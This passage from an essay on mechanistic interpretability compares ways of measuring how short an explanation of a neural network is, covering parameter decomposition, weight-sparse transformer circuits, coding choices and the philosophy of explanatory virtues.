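The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the component, and α is the number of bits used to record how strongly each rank-one piece affects the output. The researcher has to choose α, and the choice determines what counts as one component. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two rank-one pieces take 18 bits each as separate components, or 26 bits together as one merged component. Merging them saves bits if the model uses both pieces on more than 44% of the inputs where it uses either. With α = 32, the threshold is 76%. At α = 0, everything merges into one component, which is the original network.

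In practice, training uses approximations to this formula, and Braun and colleagues tested them on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. The method found a component for each function, though some components also contained part of a second function. The method needed a special adjustment to work on the smallest toy network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale by training a second network to predict which components each input needs. Training shrinks the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts, so a wrong prediction damages the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to shrink them. They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained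 about 10,000 rank-one components, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces, with the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The short description therefore performs like the model did after an eighth of its training. But an adversary can find ways of removing the supposedly unneeded pieces that ruin the output. After 20 steps of search, the altered model's predictions add an average of 0.83 nats of surprise relative to the original's, and after 320 steps they add 40 nats.

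Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such attack, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from parts that hardly matter in normal use. Structureless noise causes the same problem in proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone would realistically want to perform.

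Editing a single piece by hand changed the model's predictions of emoticons, which is some evidence that the pieces are real parts of the mechanism. It is doubtful that this works at scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the decompositions become uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing them.

### Counting the connections in a circuit

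OpenAI researchers have tried training models that are easier to describe in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it chooses the code that follows a variable's name, which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. The score is the geometric mean of the number of connections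 in these circuits.

The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the model in place severely damaged performance on the tasks.

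Weight-sparse models have simpler circuits but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team doesn't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

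The team has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed a quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The method could eventually help explain existing models, but the results are preliminary.

### The performance level behind each score

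These methods compare explanations with one another, and the comparison depends on a choice about performance. None of them sets a length below which an explanation is short enough.

| Method | What it counts | How performance enters |
|---|---|---|
| Description length of features | Bits for naming active features and giving their strengths | The researcher sets a maximum error |
| Parameter decomposition | Components used on each input, and their rank | The researcher sets the balance between size and accuracy in training |
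| Weight-sparse circuits | Nonzero connections | The researcher sets a target loss, normally 0.15 |

A loss of 0.15 nats corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. Counting connections gives no reason to choose this figure over 80% or 99%, so we still have to decide how much performance is enough. The choice matters less for comparing models, since Gao and colleagues found a roughly 16-fold difference at every target they tried. But it affects the size of any one circuit, because a stricter target requires more connections.

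In principle, minimum description length avoids the choice by adding the bits for the errors to the bits for the explanation, but this doesn't work if the explanation has to be sent again for every input. For the 67-million-parameter model, naming 205 pieces out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits at each position. Someone who knew nothing about the model could write down the next token in 16 bits. The shortest description of the text would therefore leave out the explanation.

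The list of pieces makes sense only as part of a description of the computation, and it isn't clear how to measure that description's length. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of what the model does with them. Rank is also an imperfect measure of a piece's simplicity, since one rank-one piece in their decomposition sometimes seemed to serve two unrelated computations. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to discourage this, but say that a principled measure is still missing.

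### Dependence on the code

Even the 2,700 bits depend on the choice of code. They include the order in which the pieces are listed, which is irrelevant, and a code that ignores the order needs only about 1,440. More data doesn't make this difference negligible, because it recurs at every position. The choice of reference class causes the same difficulty in surprise accounting.

The choice of code can also affect which features look natural. The comparison between two and three dictionary entries depends on encoding each entry separately. Encoding all the entries together would take the same number of bits with or without splitting, since either dictionary can be worked out from the other.

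Ayonrinde and colleagues consider another code, in which some features are sent only when a more general one is active. Suppose half of all inputs involve an animal, and half of those involve a bird. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input. Sending an entry for "animal", and one for "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 1.5 bits. The second code is shorter even though it has more active features on average.

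Counting a circuit's connections still assumes a code for describing them, but leaves that code unstated. The count can also disagree with the description length in bits. Suppose a circuit shrinks from 100 connections to 90 when its model grows from 10 million possible weights to a billion. The count falls by a tenth, but identifying each weight now takes about 30 bits instead of 23, so the total rises from about 2,300 bits to 2,700. When the two measures disagree like this, it's hard to say which circuit is simpler.

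### Short descriptions of the wrong thing

A very short description can have nothing to do with the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of inventing a separate component for each training input that produces the right output for that input. One more component, supposedly never needed, makes them all sum to the original weights. With a million inputs, naming the right component takes 20 bits. This is the lookup table again, and someone could build it without looking inside the model.

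The researchers exclude such cases by requiring the output to be preserved whichever combination of unneeded components is removed. The fake decomposition would fail this test because leaving in some of the other inputs' components would disrupt the answer. This is a good defence, but it is a causal test added to the length measure. Length alone isn't enough for circuits either. Gao and colleagues say that replacing components with their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence in a circuit would require something like causal scrubbing.

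A description can also be short but hard for people to understand. A compressed computer file, for example, is shorter than the original text but much harder to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement, that a person can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Otherwise, a person studying a dictionary of 25,000 features would have to consider over 300 million pairs.

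In practice, smaller circuits seem easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

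### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that simplicity is only one of the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect these qualities from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them mathematical definitions. Besides simplicity, they attach most importance to being fruitful and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that wasn't available when someone devised it. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it worse, so nobody can quietly patch it when it fails.

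They also value explanations that cover many observations with the same parts, and think most work on circuits neglects this. For example, if 20 tasks each need a circuit of 20 connections, the average circuit size is 20 whether the circuits share all their connections or none.

Someone who sees explanation as compression can reply that this is a fault in what the researchers chose to describe. A single description of all 20 tasks would need 20 connections in the first case and 400 in the second, so it would reward sharing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they describe unification as a drive towards compression when there is a lot to explain. Their definition of "hard to vary" is also close to description length. An explanation *E* qualifies if no small edit increases

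log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

where accuracy is the probability that *E* gives to the data. If both terms are in bits and complexity means the length of *E*, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit shortens the total.

The reply works less well for the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation must meet before it is judged on any of the virtues. A valid explanation has to refer to real parts of the model and trace a chain of causes from input to output. The fake decomposition doesn't meet these conditions, however few bits it takes. Compression can help choose among valid explanations but can't establish that they are valid.

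Description length may give some indication of an explanation's fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that models with shorter descriptions often generalise better, which is a reason to expect short explanations to make good predictions. But researchers can also test the predictions directly. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text so far. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.
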